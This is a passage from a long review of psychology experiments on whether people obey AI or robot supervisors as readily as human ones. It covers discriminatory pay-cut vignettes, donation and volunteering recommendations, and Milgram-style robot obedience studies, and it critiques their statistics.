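Study 3 had no ordinary human supervisor for comparison, so it is unclear whether the flattering description raised obedience or the unflattering one lowered it. In Study 2, participants learned nothing about the human supervisor's empathy, and adherence to his orders was 0.37. Adherence was 0.11 lower than that for the unempathetic Alex and only 0.05 higher for the empathetic one. The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that much of the effect came from making Alex sound bad at his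 job.

A better experiment would vary planning and empathy separately, for both a human and an AI supervisor. It could also tell half the participants that the supervisor has never spoken to Jamie and has only read the personnel file. If participants obey because they assume the supervisor knows something they don't, the empathetic Alex should lose most of his advantage among these participants.

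### Blaming an AI that seems to have a mind

Lanz and colleagues offer another explanation for why the AI called Alex was not obeyed more. Seeming to have a mind may make an AI more persuasive, but it may also make people blame it more for a discriminatory order, and the two effects could cancel out. They base this explanation on two earlier papers.

In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) had participants judge seven cases from the news, such as an AI beauty-contest judge that chose mostly light-skinned winners. When a case included a violation, participants thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but did not judge the organisation, the programmers or the users more harshly. Those who saw more of a mind in the AI also attributed more wrongness and intention to it. This was a correlation, so people may have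 inferred a mind from the wrongdoing. Even when the case included a violation, only 43.5% of participants were sure that one had occurred.

The other, *When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022), is an experiment with a physical robot. In it, 179 students at a university in Asia did a football quiz and a passing game under a robot supervisor. Half met "Paul", which had an animated face and an American accent, and the rest met "Robot 17,541", which had a blank screen and a mechanical voice. Both robots told students they had done very badly, in front of a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each student could then turn a knob from 1 to 7 to divert power from the robot, which would fall into something like a coma at 7.

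Students who met Paul thought robots had more agency, with an average rating of 5.41 out of 7 compared with 4.92. Students who gave higher agency ratings found the criticism more abusive, and those who found it more abusive turned the knob further. Yam and colleagues conclude from these linked results that workers are more spiteful towards human-like robot bosses.

But the students did not punish Paul more. Meeting Paul had a correlation of 0.01 with turning the knob and −0.01 with feeling abused. The conclusion depends on an indirect effect of 0.08 points on the seven-point knob. The students' views about agency also differed before the robot criticised them, and someone who already thinks robots can plan their actions may be more likely to call one rude. In a second experiment, 164 students watched the robot criticise their partner instead. The indirect effect was 0.04, and again there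 was almost no direct relationship.

A pilot study described in a footnote supports the claim better. After watching videos of a supervisor criticising them, 296 people rated the human-like robot as more abusive (4.13) than the mechanical one (3.68). They rated a human supervisor at 4.37, which was not significantly different from the human-like robot's rating.

Lanz and colleagues' results are a problem for the idea that blame cancelled out the effect of perceived mind. If people resist supervisors who seem abusive, they should resist humans at least as much as human-like machines, yet participants obeyed humans more. *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022) adds to the problem. Its participants often explained an AI's wrongdoing by saying that it was programmed and had no intention, while they saw humans as highly intentional.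 For the idea to hold, blame would have to reduce obedience to machines but not to humans, and by almost exactly as much as perceived mind increased it. A simpler explanation is that neither effect was large.

It is also unclear whether blaming the AI would make an officer refuse. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes a study by Minjoo Joo in which people blamed an AI more when they thought it had a human-like mind, and tended to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame. An officer who divided it the same way might feel less responsible for entering the pay cut and so be more likely to obey. However, Joo studied observers, not people carrying out orders.

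More recent evidence also suggests that the link between mind and blame is weak. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm. Although 36% assigned some fault to the AI itself, the amount correlated at only 0.12 with perceived agency and 0.11 with perceived experience, and neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated the minds of AI systems they used in daily life rather than those in the cases, which could have hidden a stronger link.

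The effect of human features probably depends on what the machine is doing. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reports that people liked service robots more, and forgave more of their mistakes, when the robots seemed human. An AI supervisor that spends most of the week helping the officer with his work might build some of this goodwill before it orders a pay cut. Participants in the pay-cut experiments met their supervisor only minutes before the order.

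### The minds people see in current AI

If people now see far more of a mind in software than participants saw in CompNet, the results of Studies 2 and 3 may no longer apply.

People don't seem to see much of a mind in AIs. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 Americans rated the agency and experience of AIs, animals, people and objects from 0 to 100. The 14 AIs scored between 22 and 39 for agency and between 5 and 17 for experience, while an adult human scored 94 and 97. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. In the mock-jury experiment a year later, 66% of participants gave the AI they used a score of zero for both agency and experience.

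Other research seems to contradict this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which most people in a representative American sample attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. But "some degree" can be very little. If 60% of people rated ChatGPT's experience at 5 out of 100 and everyone else rated it at 0, a majority would attribute some experience to it, but the average rating would be only 3.

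Colombatto and Fleming also found that frequent users attributed a greater capacity for experience to ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who see a mind in it may use it more. Ladak and colleagues cite an experiment that favours the first explanation, in which people rated ChatGPT higher on agency and experience after seeing its replies to three short prompts. An employee who talks to an AI supervisor every day might see much more of a mind in it than participants saw in CompNet.

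The way a company describes its software can also affect how people see the software's mind. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that describing language models as companions changes which mental capacities people see in them. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) found in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* that describing an AI as sentient increased perceived mind more than describing it as autonomous did, but describing it as autonomous did more to make it seem threatening. Advertising an AI supervisor's independence may therefore worry staff more than it impresses them.

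Current systems probably still seem to have much less of a mind than a human manager does, so if perceived mind explains obedience, people should obey them less. But in the coin experiment from December 2025, people followed ChatGPT's rule as often as another person's, although they presumably thought the person had more of a mind. This is evidence against perceived mind explaining obedience in general. It could still explain obedience in moral decisions like the pay cut, the kind Bigman and Gray's argument was about.

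Researchers could test this with a working chatbot boss like Charlie, the AI leader in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Participants would work with it for several days and rate how much of a mind it seemed to have before it ordered the pay cut, so that they could not adjust their ratings to justify what they had done. If some versions of the chatbot were rated as high as a human and people still obeyed them less, perceived mind would not explain the difference. If people obeyed those versions as much as a human, a company could weaken its staff's reluctance to carry out harmful orders just by making its software more personable.

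## Experiments in which an AI supervisor asks for good deeds

The pay-cut experiments don't show whether people resisted CompNet out of conscience or just took less notice of software. One way to separate these explanations is to have an AI supervisor ask for something good. If people ignore that too, their lower obedience to the harmful order is weak evidence of moral resistance.

Xu and colleagues ran six vignette experiments of this kind through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. They posted the results in 2024, and the journal *Acta Psychologica Sinica* published them in November 2025. The experiments had 1,463 participants, and pilot studies had another 179. People followed the AI supervisor less than the human one in all six experiments, although in Experiment 3 this happened only when the supervisor would evaluate what they gave.

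### Volunteering, walking and donating

In Experiment 1a, 180 people imagined being junior employees at a company that organised environmental volunteering at weekends. They first chose how many of the year's 832 weekend hours they would give. Their supervisor, either Manager Wang or Algorithm CSD300, then sent an email recommending 416 hours, or eight hours every weekend. The participants then made a final choice.

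Xu and colleagues calculated adherence with the same formula as in the pay-cut experiments. It averaged 0.67 under the human supervisor, Manager Wang, and 0.34 under the AI, so an employee who first offered 100 hours would end up offering about 312 under Manager Wang and 207 under the AI. The other experiments used different good deeds.

| Experiment | Recommendation | Adherence to human | Adherence to AI |
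|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Volunteer 416 hours a year for the environment | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 1b | Walk 98,000 steps in a week to raise money for disabled people | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 2 | Give 5,600 yuan of a 10,000-yuan bonus to a team member in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Give 5,600 yuan of such a bonus to earthquake relief (supervisor evaluates the donation) | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Give 5,600 yuan of such a bonus towards surgery for a colleague's child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
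| 5 | Volunteer 416 hours a year at a children's home (AI described impersonally) | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Experiment 1a has the second-widest gap, after Experiment 2, but it is the weakest evidence. The gap was barely significant (p = 0.047) and no longer significant once Xu and colleagues controlled for age, gender, and familiarity with and knowledge of AI (p = 0.067).

A few odd answers could also have distorted the gap of 0.33 between the two groups' average scores. The formula divides by the distance between the first choice and the recommendation, so it gives extreme scores when that distance is small. Someone who first offers 400 hours and then drops to 200 scores −12.5. One such person among the 87 in the AI group would lower the group's average by about 0.15, and could explain why its standard deviation was 1.46 when the human group's was 0.53. An extreme score in the other direction is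 just as possible, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The main evidence for a real difference comes from the other experiments, which agree with each other fairly well.

These were recommendations rather than orders. The message in Experiment 1b even said that employees were free to choose, and 50 people in a pilot study rated such requests as low on exploitation and high on autonomy. But participants in Experiment 1a also read that the supervisor evaluated them every day and took all their behaviour into account. An employee might reasonably expect consequences for ignoring such a supervisor's recommendation, so it falls somewhere between advice and a directive.

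Participants said what they would do, but nobody walked or donated anything. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that stated intentions may not carry over to behaviour, and it is easy to be generous with an imaginary bonus. The hypothetical setting probably inflated adherence under both supervisors, so it is less of a problem for the comparison between them.

### Moral judgement or general discounting

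If people judge harmful orders more strictly when a machine gives them, the gap between human and AI supervisors should be wider for harmful orders than for good requests.

The gap between AI and human supervisors seems to be slightly narrower for harmful orders than for good deeds. In the two pay-cut experiments that compared an ordinary human with an AI, the AI's orders shifted people's responses about three quarters as much as the human's did. In the good-deed comparisons in the table, the AI's requests shifted responses between 51% and 70% as much. Measured in standard deviations, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.29 for the harmful orders, and between 0.30 and 0.37 for the good deeds in Experiments 1a, 1b, 2 and 4.

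So general discounting could account for the whole gap in the pay-cut experiments. But the comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differed in country, task and how much pressure the supervisor applied. Those differences could mask a modest moral component.

Conscience may still strongly discourage people from following harmful orders, whether the supervisor is a human or an AI. In the comparisons in the table, people went at least 64% of the way to a human supervisor's recommendation to do good, but only between 26% and 42% of the way to a human supervisor's order to harm a single parent, even though the harmful requests in the imagined office were directives and the good ones were only recommendations. A wish to look good may explain part of the difference, because people moved only about a quarter of the way in the half of Experiment 3 where the supervisor would ignore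 the donation. An experiment could separate moral judgement from a general tendency to discount an AI's requests by having a human or an AI order the officer either to cut Jamie's pay or to raise it by the same amount. If people followed the AI less than the human by the same margin for both orders, moral judgement would not explain the gap.

People sometimes respond better to machines than to humans. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *人与机器,谁的建议更容易被采纳* that decision-makers favoured human advice on subjective questions but machine advice on objective ones. Wang, Long and colleagues (2025) found in *负面绩效反馈下员工绩效改进动机的人机比较* that, in objective tasks, negative feedback from an AI motivated people to improve more than the same feedback from a human manager did.

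This is a problem for anyone relying on discounting to protect Jamie. How much to give to a sick child is a personal decision, and people may feel that software shouldn't make it. But a pay cut can look like arithmetic. If CompNet presented the $4,151 as the result of a forecast of sick days, an officer might treat the cut as an objective question and follow the software more readily than he would follow a human.

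### Worry about being judged

Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to evaluation apprehension, the worry about being judged badly by an observer. A junior employee who gives nothing to a colleague's sick child may dread what Manager Liu will think of him, but he may not care what an algorithm thinks, or may doubt that it thinks at all.

In Experiment 2, participants rated statements such as "If I perform poorly, Manager Liu/Algorithm CompNet will look down on me". Average worry was 4.25 out of 7 under the human and 3.83 under the AI, and people who worried more moved further towards the recommendation. But in a mediation analysis, this worry accounted for only 0.04 of the 0.35 gap in adherence between the two supervisors, about 11%. Participants also rated the statements after deciding how much to give, so someone who had given a lot might have reported more worry to explain it.

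Worry may have mattered more in Experiment 4. Xu and colleagues attribute an effect of 0.05 to worry and find a remaining effect of 0.07 that was not statistically significant. They describe this as full mediation, but the remaining effect is larger than the part they explained, and its confidence interval only just includes zero. The two effects add up to 0.12, about half the 0.25 gap between the supervisors, possibly because the analysis coded the supervisors as −1 and 1, which halves every effect. If so, worry would account for about 40% of the gap.

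The questionnaire may not measure some worries that matter at work. An officer can be certain that CompNet will lower his rating and still disagree that it will "look down on" him. However, the review *How AI Reshapes Human Morality* supports the general idea, concluding that people who interact with AI care less about their social image and become less sensitive to being judged.

In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), participants could punish someone who had acted selfishly. They punished selfishness more harshly if the person had received advice to be generous, and more leniently if the advice had been to be selfish. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no difference. If this applies to offices, colleagues might be more lenient with an officer who cut Jamie's pay because a supervisor had told him to, whether that supervisor was software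 or a human.

### Supervisors that score everything

In Experiment 3, Xu and colleagues varied whether the supervisor would judge the good deed. The 272 participants imagined receiving a 10,000-yuan bonus just as their company was collecting donations for earthquake relief. Half read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including the donation, and write a personal report on them. The rest read that the supervisor would evaluate only their performance and ignore the donation.

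When the donation counted, adherence was 0.72 under the human supervisor and 0.50 under the AI. When it didn't count, adherence averaged 0.26 and did not differ significantly between supervisors. Xu and colleagues' test results are consistent with each other only if people followed the AI slightly more than the human when the donation didn't count.

| Supervisor | Evaluates the donation | Ignores the donation |
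|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.72 | about 0.21 |
| AI | 0.50 | about 0.31 |

People gave less weight to the AI's recommendation only when somebody was going to judge them, apparently because a human's judgement mattered more to them than an AI's. That makes it hard to argue that people simply don't listen to machines. The AI's small advantage in the right-hand column of the table could easily be chance.

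People also changed their donations much more for an AI that evaluated them than for a human who ignored them. A human manager can't watch everything an officer does, but software that assigns the officer's tasks can record each one. If the results of Experiment 3 hold in real offices, an AI supervisor that scores everything could get more obedience than a busy human manager, even though people worry less about the AI's opinion.

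Known penalties might remove the remaining gap. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) tested this with real money and 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany. Each student secretly drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 and reported the number. One winner per session would receive €15 times the number they reported, unless an auditor caught them lying. Almost every card was a 2, so an honest winner would usually get €30, while a liar could claim up to €90.

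The auditor was either a human or a computer program, and both followed the same rules:

1. The higher the reported number, the more likely the auditor was to check the card. A report of 6 had a 60% chance of a check.
2. If the check exposed a lie, the auditor drew a number at random to decide whether to punish it. Bigger lies were more likely to bring a penalty.
3. A punished winner received only €7.50 times the number on the card.

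A student who drew a 2 and reported a 6 had a 40% chance of getting €15 and a 60% chance of getting €90. The average payoff was €60, twice the reward for an honest report.

When students knew the rules, they behaved similarly whether the auditor was a human or a program. About half lied in each group, and 12.5% told the biggest possible lie to the human, compared with 10% to the program. When students did not know the rules, 47% told the biggest lie to the program, compared with 21% to the human. Not knowing the odds seems to have made them bolder mainly towards the program. The percentages are uncertain because the groups were small, with only 39 liars in the two conditions with hidden rules.

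Fear of a penalty can discourage both lying for money and refusing to harm a single parent, though the two acts are very different. Students who knew the odds seem to have feared the program's penalty about as much as the human's. But participants in Experiment 3 knew only that there would be a report, not what would happen to them if it was bad. They may have found it easier to imagine disappointing a manager than an algorithm. An officer who knows he will lose a fixed amount of his bonus each time he overrules an instruction has less reason to care whether a manager or an algorithm is counting.

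Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *从显性威慑到隐性内化*, likewise found that people behaved more honestly when an AI openly monitored them. Employers have good reason to want this effect, since it could deter fraud, but a system that scores people on following every instruction also deters them from refusing harmful ones.

### People who see human qualities in machines

If people worry less about an AI's opinion because it isn't human, those who readily see human qualities in machines should treat human and AI supervisors more alike. Xu and colleagues tested this in Experiment 4 by measuring that inclination, which they call anthropomorphic tendency.

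Among people with a low tendency, adherence was 0.30 lower under the AI than under the human, a statistically significant difference. Among people with a high tendency, it was 0.19 lower, a difference that was not significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gap disappears in people with a high tendency.

These numbers don't support that conclusion. An effect of 0.19 is not zero, and one effect can be significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ. The difference between them here is 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, of about −0.21 to 0.43. If anthropomorphic tendency had no influence, a difference at least this large would appear about half the time.

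The abstract goes further and claims that people with a stronger tendency follow the AI more. Even a reliable narrowing of the gap would not establish this, because the gap would also narrow if these people followed the human less. Experiment 4 does not show whether a company could predict who will obey an AI supervisor by measuring this tendency.

### An AI that introduces itself

Experiment 5 is better evidence about anthropomorphic design, because Xu and colleagues randomly assigned the design. A third of the 330 participants had a human supervisor. Another third had Archie, an AI that introduced itself in the first person ("Hi! I'm Archie. I'm your department manager"). The rest read an impersonal description of an algorithm called CyBer, which had the same strong analytical abilities.

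Adherence was 0.72 under the human, 0.62 under Archie and 0.42 under CyBer. Giving the AI a human-sounding name and a few sentences in the first person closed two thirds of the gap between the human and the impersonal AI. An employee who first offered 100 hours would end at about 296 for Archie and 233 for CyBer. Participants rated Archie only modestly more human-like than CyBer (4.90 versus 4.27 out of 7).

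This seems to contradict the pay-cut experiment in which participants obeyed an AI with emotions and a human-like voice no more than they obeyed CompNet. That AI also had a human name, so its design was about as human-like as Archie's.

Chance may explain part of the contradiction. The difference between Archie and CyBer was 0.20, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.35, and the pay-cut experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.05. Both results are therefore compatible with a small benefit from human-like design, which chance may have exaggerated in Experiment 5.

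The kind of request could also matter. Lanz and colleagues suspected that blame cancelled out the appeal of an AI's human features. A friendly AI that asks for help at a children's home gives people no reason to blame it, so this would not happen. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, found that people react less strongly to unethical decisions by an AI than to those by a human. They strengthened this reaction by making the AI seem more human and adjusting people's expectations. Because they combined the two measures, it is unclear how much the human features contributed, but the result suggests that such features can strengthen people's objections to a harmful order.

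Human-like design does not reliably increase influence even when nobody gets hurt. In four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni, described in Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), people liked human-like AI agents more but were less influenced by them. In a trivia quiz, the more human-like people found an agent, the less often they changed their answers to match the agent's. They also listened more to a robotic voice than to a human-like one on moral questions, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges them. Scott-Sharoni attributes this to people seeing machines as more objective. These agents had no authority over anyone, so Archie's position as a manager may have made his friendliness more effective.

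How an AI is made to seem human may also matter. In *The impact of anthropomorphism on perceived warmth-competence of AI and human-AI cooperation*, Cui, Qiao and Liu (2026) found that human-like written descriptions made people more willing to work with an AI, partly by making it seem warmer, while pictures of human-like robots made them less willing. Archie existed only as text, the format that made people more willing to cooperate in their experiments.

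Xu and colleagues recommend human-like names and first-person messages to companies that want staff to follow an AI's moral advice. The software would still have these features when it recommended something harmful. If they raise compliance with any instruction, a company that adopted them to encourage donations would also make its staff less likely to refuse an order for a discriminatory pay cut. No experiment appears to have shown this effect for harmful orders, and the closest one, on pay cuts, found no increase in obedience.

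## Robots in the role of the experimenter in obedience studies

The supervisors in the pay-cut and good-deed experiments each sent one message and did not follow up if participants ignored it. A real boss would probably ask again. In obedience experiments, someone in authority tells the participant to continue each time they try to stop, and psychologists record whether the participant gives in. Since 2013, several teams have given the authority role to a robot.

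### Milgram's shock experiments

All these teams borrowed from the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram, a Yale psychologist, ran in the early 1960s. Each participant acted as a teacher who tested a learner on word pairs and gave him an electric shock for every mistake. The shocks rose in steps to 450 volts. They were fake and the learner was an actor, but Milgram led participants to believe that both were genuine. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm phrases. If he still refused, the experiment ended.

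In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, the teacher could not see the learner but heard his recorded protests from another room. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to the highest shock.

Obedience depended heavily on the setting. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) pooled 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% obeyed to the end. The factors that affected obedience included the experimenter's distance from the teacher, the teacher's distance from the learner, and pressure from other people to disobey.

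When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth of teachers obeyed to the end. Some gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and told him they were following instructions. This quiet non-compliance worked because he couldn't see the switches. An AI supervisor is not in the room either, but it can usually see the figure an officer enters in the payroll.

In another version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow teachers refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. An officer who receives an order on his own screen may never learn that a colleague has already refused the same order, so he would lack the encouragement that Milgram's participants had.

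Doliński tested 40 people in each of four conditions and found that the experimenter's physical presence raised obedience, while the learner's presence reduced it. The second result suggests that an officer ordered to cut a single parent's salary may be more likely to obey if he knows her only from the payroll.

In Milgram's experiments, refusing was enough to stop the shocks, because nobody called in another volunteer to finish giving them once a teacher had held out against the fourth command. Refusal may be less effective in a company, which can assign the task to somebody else.

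### Handing over responsibility or sharing a goal

Milgram eventually explained obedience by what he called the agentic state, in which people see themselves as instruments of the authority's wishes and feel that the authority is responsible for what they do. Some evidence supports this. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) describes experiments in which people felt less responsibility, and less empathy for the victim's pain, when they gave real shocks under orders than when they chose freely. Only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed, 21 of them out of concern for the other person.

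A rival explanation, engaged followership, is that people obey because they identify with the experimenter's goal. They continue, even though they find it unpleasant, because they think the research is worthwhile. *Shock Treatment* (2015) argues that this explanation fits Milgram's results better, because obedience was higher in the versions where participants could more easily identify with the experimenter and his science.

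In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) told people that an online version of Milgram's task would advance either neuroscience, which seems like "hard" science, or social science. In the first two studies, people who thought they were helping neuroscience completed more trials. The effect did not appear in the third study, so the evidence for engaged followership is mixed.

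Obedience may also have more ordinary causes. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) reviews several, including the social norm against openly defying an authority, surprise at an unexpected role, and the tendency to carry on with something already begun. In Milgram's study, the first shock was mild and each later one was only slightly stronger.

These explanations lead to different expectations about robot experimenters. If people obey because of a social norm against defiance, they might defy a robot more readily, since being rude to one is less awkward. If they obey for the sake of the research, it should matter little who reads out the instructions, as long as the scientists seem to want them followed. If they obey because they hand over responsibility to the experimenter, the effect of using a robot is harder to predict, because people may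 doubt that a robot can be responsible for anything but still hold its owners responsible.

### A small robot and a tedious task

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) used a boring task instead of shocks in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*. Participants at the University of Manitoba spent up to 80 minutes changing image file extensions from ".jpg" to ".png" by hand, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers said they needed the data to train machine-learning systems, and told participants three times that they could leave whenever they liked.

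Half of the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. Anyone who tried to quit faced up to four prods, each firmer than the last, as two of the researchers explain in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The experimenter first asked them politely to go on because the team needed more data, then said that the team still didn't have enough. The third prod was that it was essential to go on, and the last was "The experiment requires that you continue."

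86% of participants with the human experimenter continued for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot. These percentages could come from groups as small as 14 and 13 people, with 12 obeying the human and 6 obeying the robot. The gap is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

People argued with the robot and offered it compromises, and many then went back to renaming files. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, though they had kept following its instructions. According to Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It*, people also complained more crudely to the robot than to the human, sometimes swearing at it. So they felt freer to object to the robot, but they often objected without going on to refuse.

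The team later varied the robot's body. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) report that about half of participants obeyed a robot, and that neither its form nor its apparent autonomy had a detectable effect. With a disc-shaped robot like a vacuum cleaner, 38% of participants finished, and with a computer server with lights, 50% did. The groups were so small that these figures are weak evidence of which machine people obey most, but a machine didn't need a friendly humanoid body to be obeyed.

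A Polish team has since repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) found that 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. This 12-point gap would be statistically significant only with well over 100 people in each group, so the Manitoba result is stronger evidence that people obey robots less than they obey humans.

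People also worked more slowly for Pepper. According to SWPS University's *When robot becomes boss*, they renamed an average of 224 files under the robot, 37% fewer than the 355 under the human. The reported time per file was 82 seconds with the robot and 23 seconds with the human. The number of files is a better measure, because a few very slow participants probably raised the robot group's average time. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take about five hours.

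Working slowly can be a form of partial refusal. It could protect many people if the harmful order were to review thousands of files for single parents, but it would do little for one assistant whose pay cut takes the officer only a few seconds to enter.

### Robot coaches and Air Force cadets

Some people may disobey a small robot because it looks like a toy. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring et al., 2021) compared robots of different sizes and shapes, then repeated the experiment with people who had learned to follow a chain of command.

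Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles. They were to practise until they felt ready for a test, which did not exist. A coach named Alex gave feedback on each image. The computer also showed invented scores just above the pass mark, so participants had reason to think they were ready. But the first four times they tried to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising. By the fourth prompt, the coach was saying that their performance was "sufficient" but that more practice was "absolutely essential". The task ended when they tried a fifth time.

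Haring and colleagues measured how long people practised between their first and fifth attempts to move on.

| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 Air Force Academy cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao (small humanoid) | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba (small disc) | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter (humanoid about six feet tall) | not tested | 7.8 minutes |

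People complied with the human for more than twice as long as with any robot. The robots did not differ reliably from each other, and people complied least with the tallest. A database that scores robots from 0 to 100 for human-likeness gives Nao 46 and Baxter 27, while Haring and colleagues put the Roomba below 1. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) likewise cites four studies in which making a robot more human-like did not significantly affect compliance, but it also describes a robot security guard that people obeyed more when they saw it as human-like.

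The cadets were no more obedient to the robots than the civilians were. They may have been more obedient to the human, but she outranked them, as a fourth-year cadet when most of them were in their first year. Their training seems to have taught them to obey people with rank rather than anything that gives instructions. An officer in a company might treat software as the cadets treated the robots until the company gave it a rank.

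The extra practice was also modest, at about ten minutes in total, or less than two and a half minutes for each of the four prompts. Haring and colleagues had no group without a coach, so some participants might have practised a little longer anyway after seeing how hard the images were. Following the coach could also have been sensible, because practice might have helped them pass the test. The extra practice harmed nobody and took only the participants' time.

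The half of the civilians who saw their coach on a video screen complied for 11.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.6 for those whose coach was in the room. This difference was just short of statistical significance, but it became significant when Haring and colleagues adjusted for how long each person had practised before the first prompt.

An AI supervisor usually has no body, but people may obey it as readily as they would a human. Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) asked people to do up to 18 embarrassing tasks, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% completed all of them, whether the instructions came from an animated figure or from a human on a video call.

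### A robot that orders electric shocks

These robots asked people to do something boring or embarrassing. *Obedience to robot* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested whether people would hurt someone because a robot told them to. It used a shortened form of Milgram's procedure that stops after ten buttons, at 150 volts, to spare participants the distress of the full version. The learner was again an actor in an adjacent room. Twenty people took orders from a professor and 20 from a humanoid robot.

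In each group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and that the two who defied the robot both stopped at button 8.

The result shows that most people in this setting will obey a robot that orders them to cause pain. It is much weaker evidence that they obey a robot as readily as a professor, because the groups were small. If 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor and only 12 of 20 (60%) obeyed the robot, the difference would still not be statistically significant (p = 0.065 on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups). It would be significant only if 11 or fewer obeyed the robot.

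Suppose 90% of people would obey the professor but only 70% would obey the robot. An experiment with 20 people per group would find a significant difference only about one time in four. If 50% would obey the robot, a 40-point gap like the one in Manitoba, the experiment would find a significant difference about three times in four.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 21 points in the professor's favour to 21 points in the robot's. A gap as large as the one in Manitoba is therefore unlikely in this setting, but the experiment could easily have missed a gap of 11 or 12 points, roughly the size of the difference in the first pay-cut experiment.

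The procedure also left little room for a difference between robot and human experimenters to appear. It had already produced 90% obedience in an earlier Polish study with a human experimenter. This shortened procedure stops at 150 volts, the level at which the learner in Milgram's best-known version first demanded to be let out. The reason to refuse becomes much stronger at that point, so the procedure can't identify people who would continue past it for a professor but not for a robot.

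### Tedium and harm

More people obeyed the robot that told them to hurt someone than the one that told them to rename files. However, the file-renaming task lasted up to 80 minutes, which gave people many more opportunities to quit than the other task, which had ten buttons to press. The difference therefore doesn't show that people are more willing to hurt a stranger than to do boring work.

In Manitoba, 86% of participants with the human and 46% of those with the robot stayed through all eight ten-minute stretches. If they quit at a steady rate, about 98% and 91% would have stayed through each stretch, a gap of only 7 points. If the shock session took about ten minutes, the robot could have had the same disadvantage there as in Manitoba, and 20 people per group would almost certainly have been too few to reveal it.

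The steady rate is a simplification, since boredom builds up and people may suddenly lose patience with a robot. But it shows that the two results need not conflict. It also suggests that a small reluctance to obey software could matter more over months of orders than in one session, unless the officer gets used to the software.

Obedience may also depend on who bears the burden of it. Renaming files for 80 minutes takes up the participant's own time, while the burden of pressing a shock button falls on someone else. The pay cut is like the shocks in this respect, because the officer loses nothing by entering it.

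### The people behind the robot

Participants may have been obeying the human researcher rather than the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* reports that Cormier and colleagues, working in Manitoba, suspected a "deflection of the authority role from the robot to a person." When participants objected so often that the robot ended the session, it told them it was notifying the lead researcher, and several became nervous or guilty. One begged it not to and apologised for having wanted to stop. Still, 76% called the robot a legitimate authority, so some may have obeyed both the robot and the researcher.

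This idea could explain part of the difference between the Manitoba and shock experiments. In Manitoba, the researchers said that they were testing the robot for the engineering department and that participants could leave at any time. The robot's demands therefore seemed to contradict the humans in charge, and participants could reasonably conclude that it was faulty. In the shock experiment, the scientists had presumably set up the generator, the buttons and the learner so that participants would give shocks, and the order to press the next button plainly matched what they wanted.

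Haring and colleagues gave their coaches "delegated authority", meaning the experimenter introduced the coach as a helper and then left. Several participants complained that the feedback wasn't much help, which Haring and colleagues suggest may have undermined the robots' authority. The human coach gave the same scripted feedback, but people may have forgiven her for it or felt rude ignoring her.

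If a machine's authority comes from the people behind it, it may matter little how much of a mind the machine seems to have. Somebody who takes orders by telephone is obeying the caller. An officer might likewise obey CompNet because he assumes that the directors installed it, know what it does and want the pay cut.

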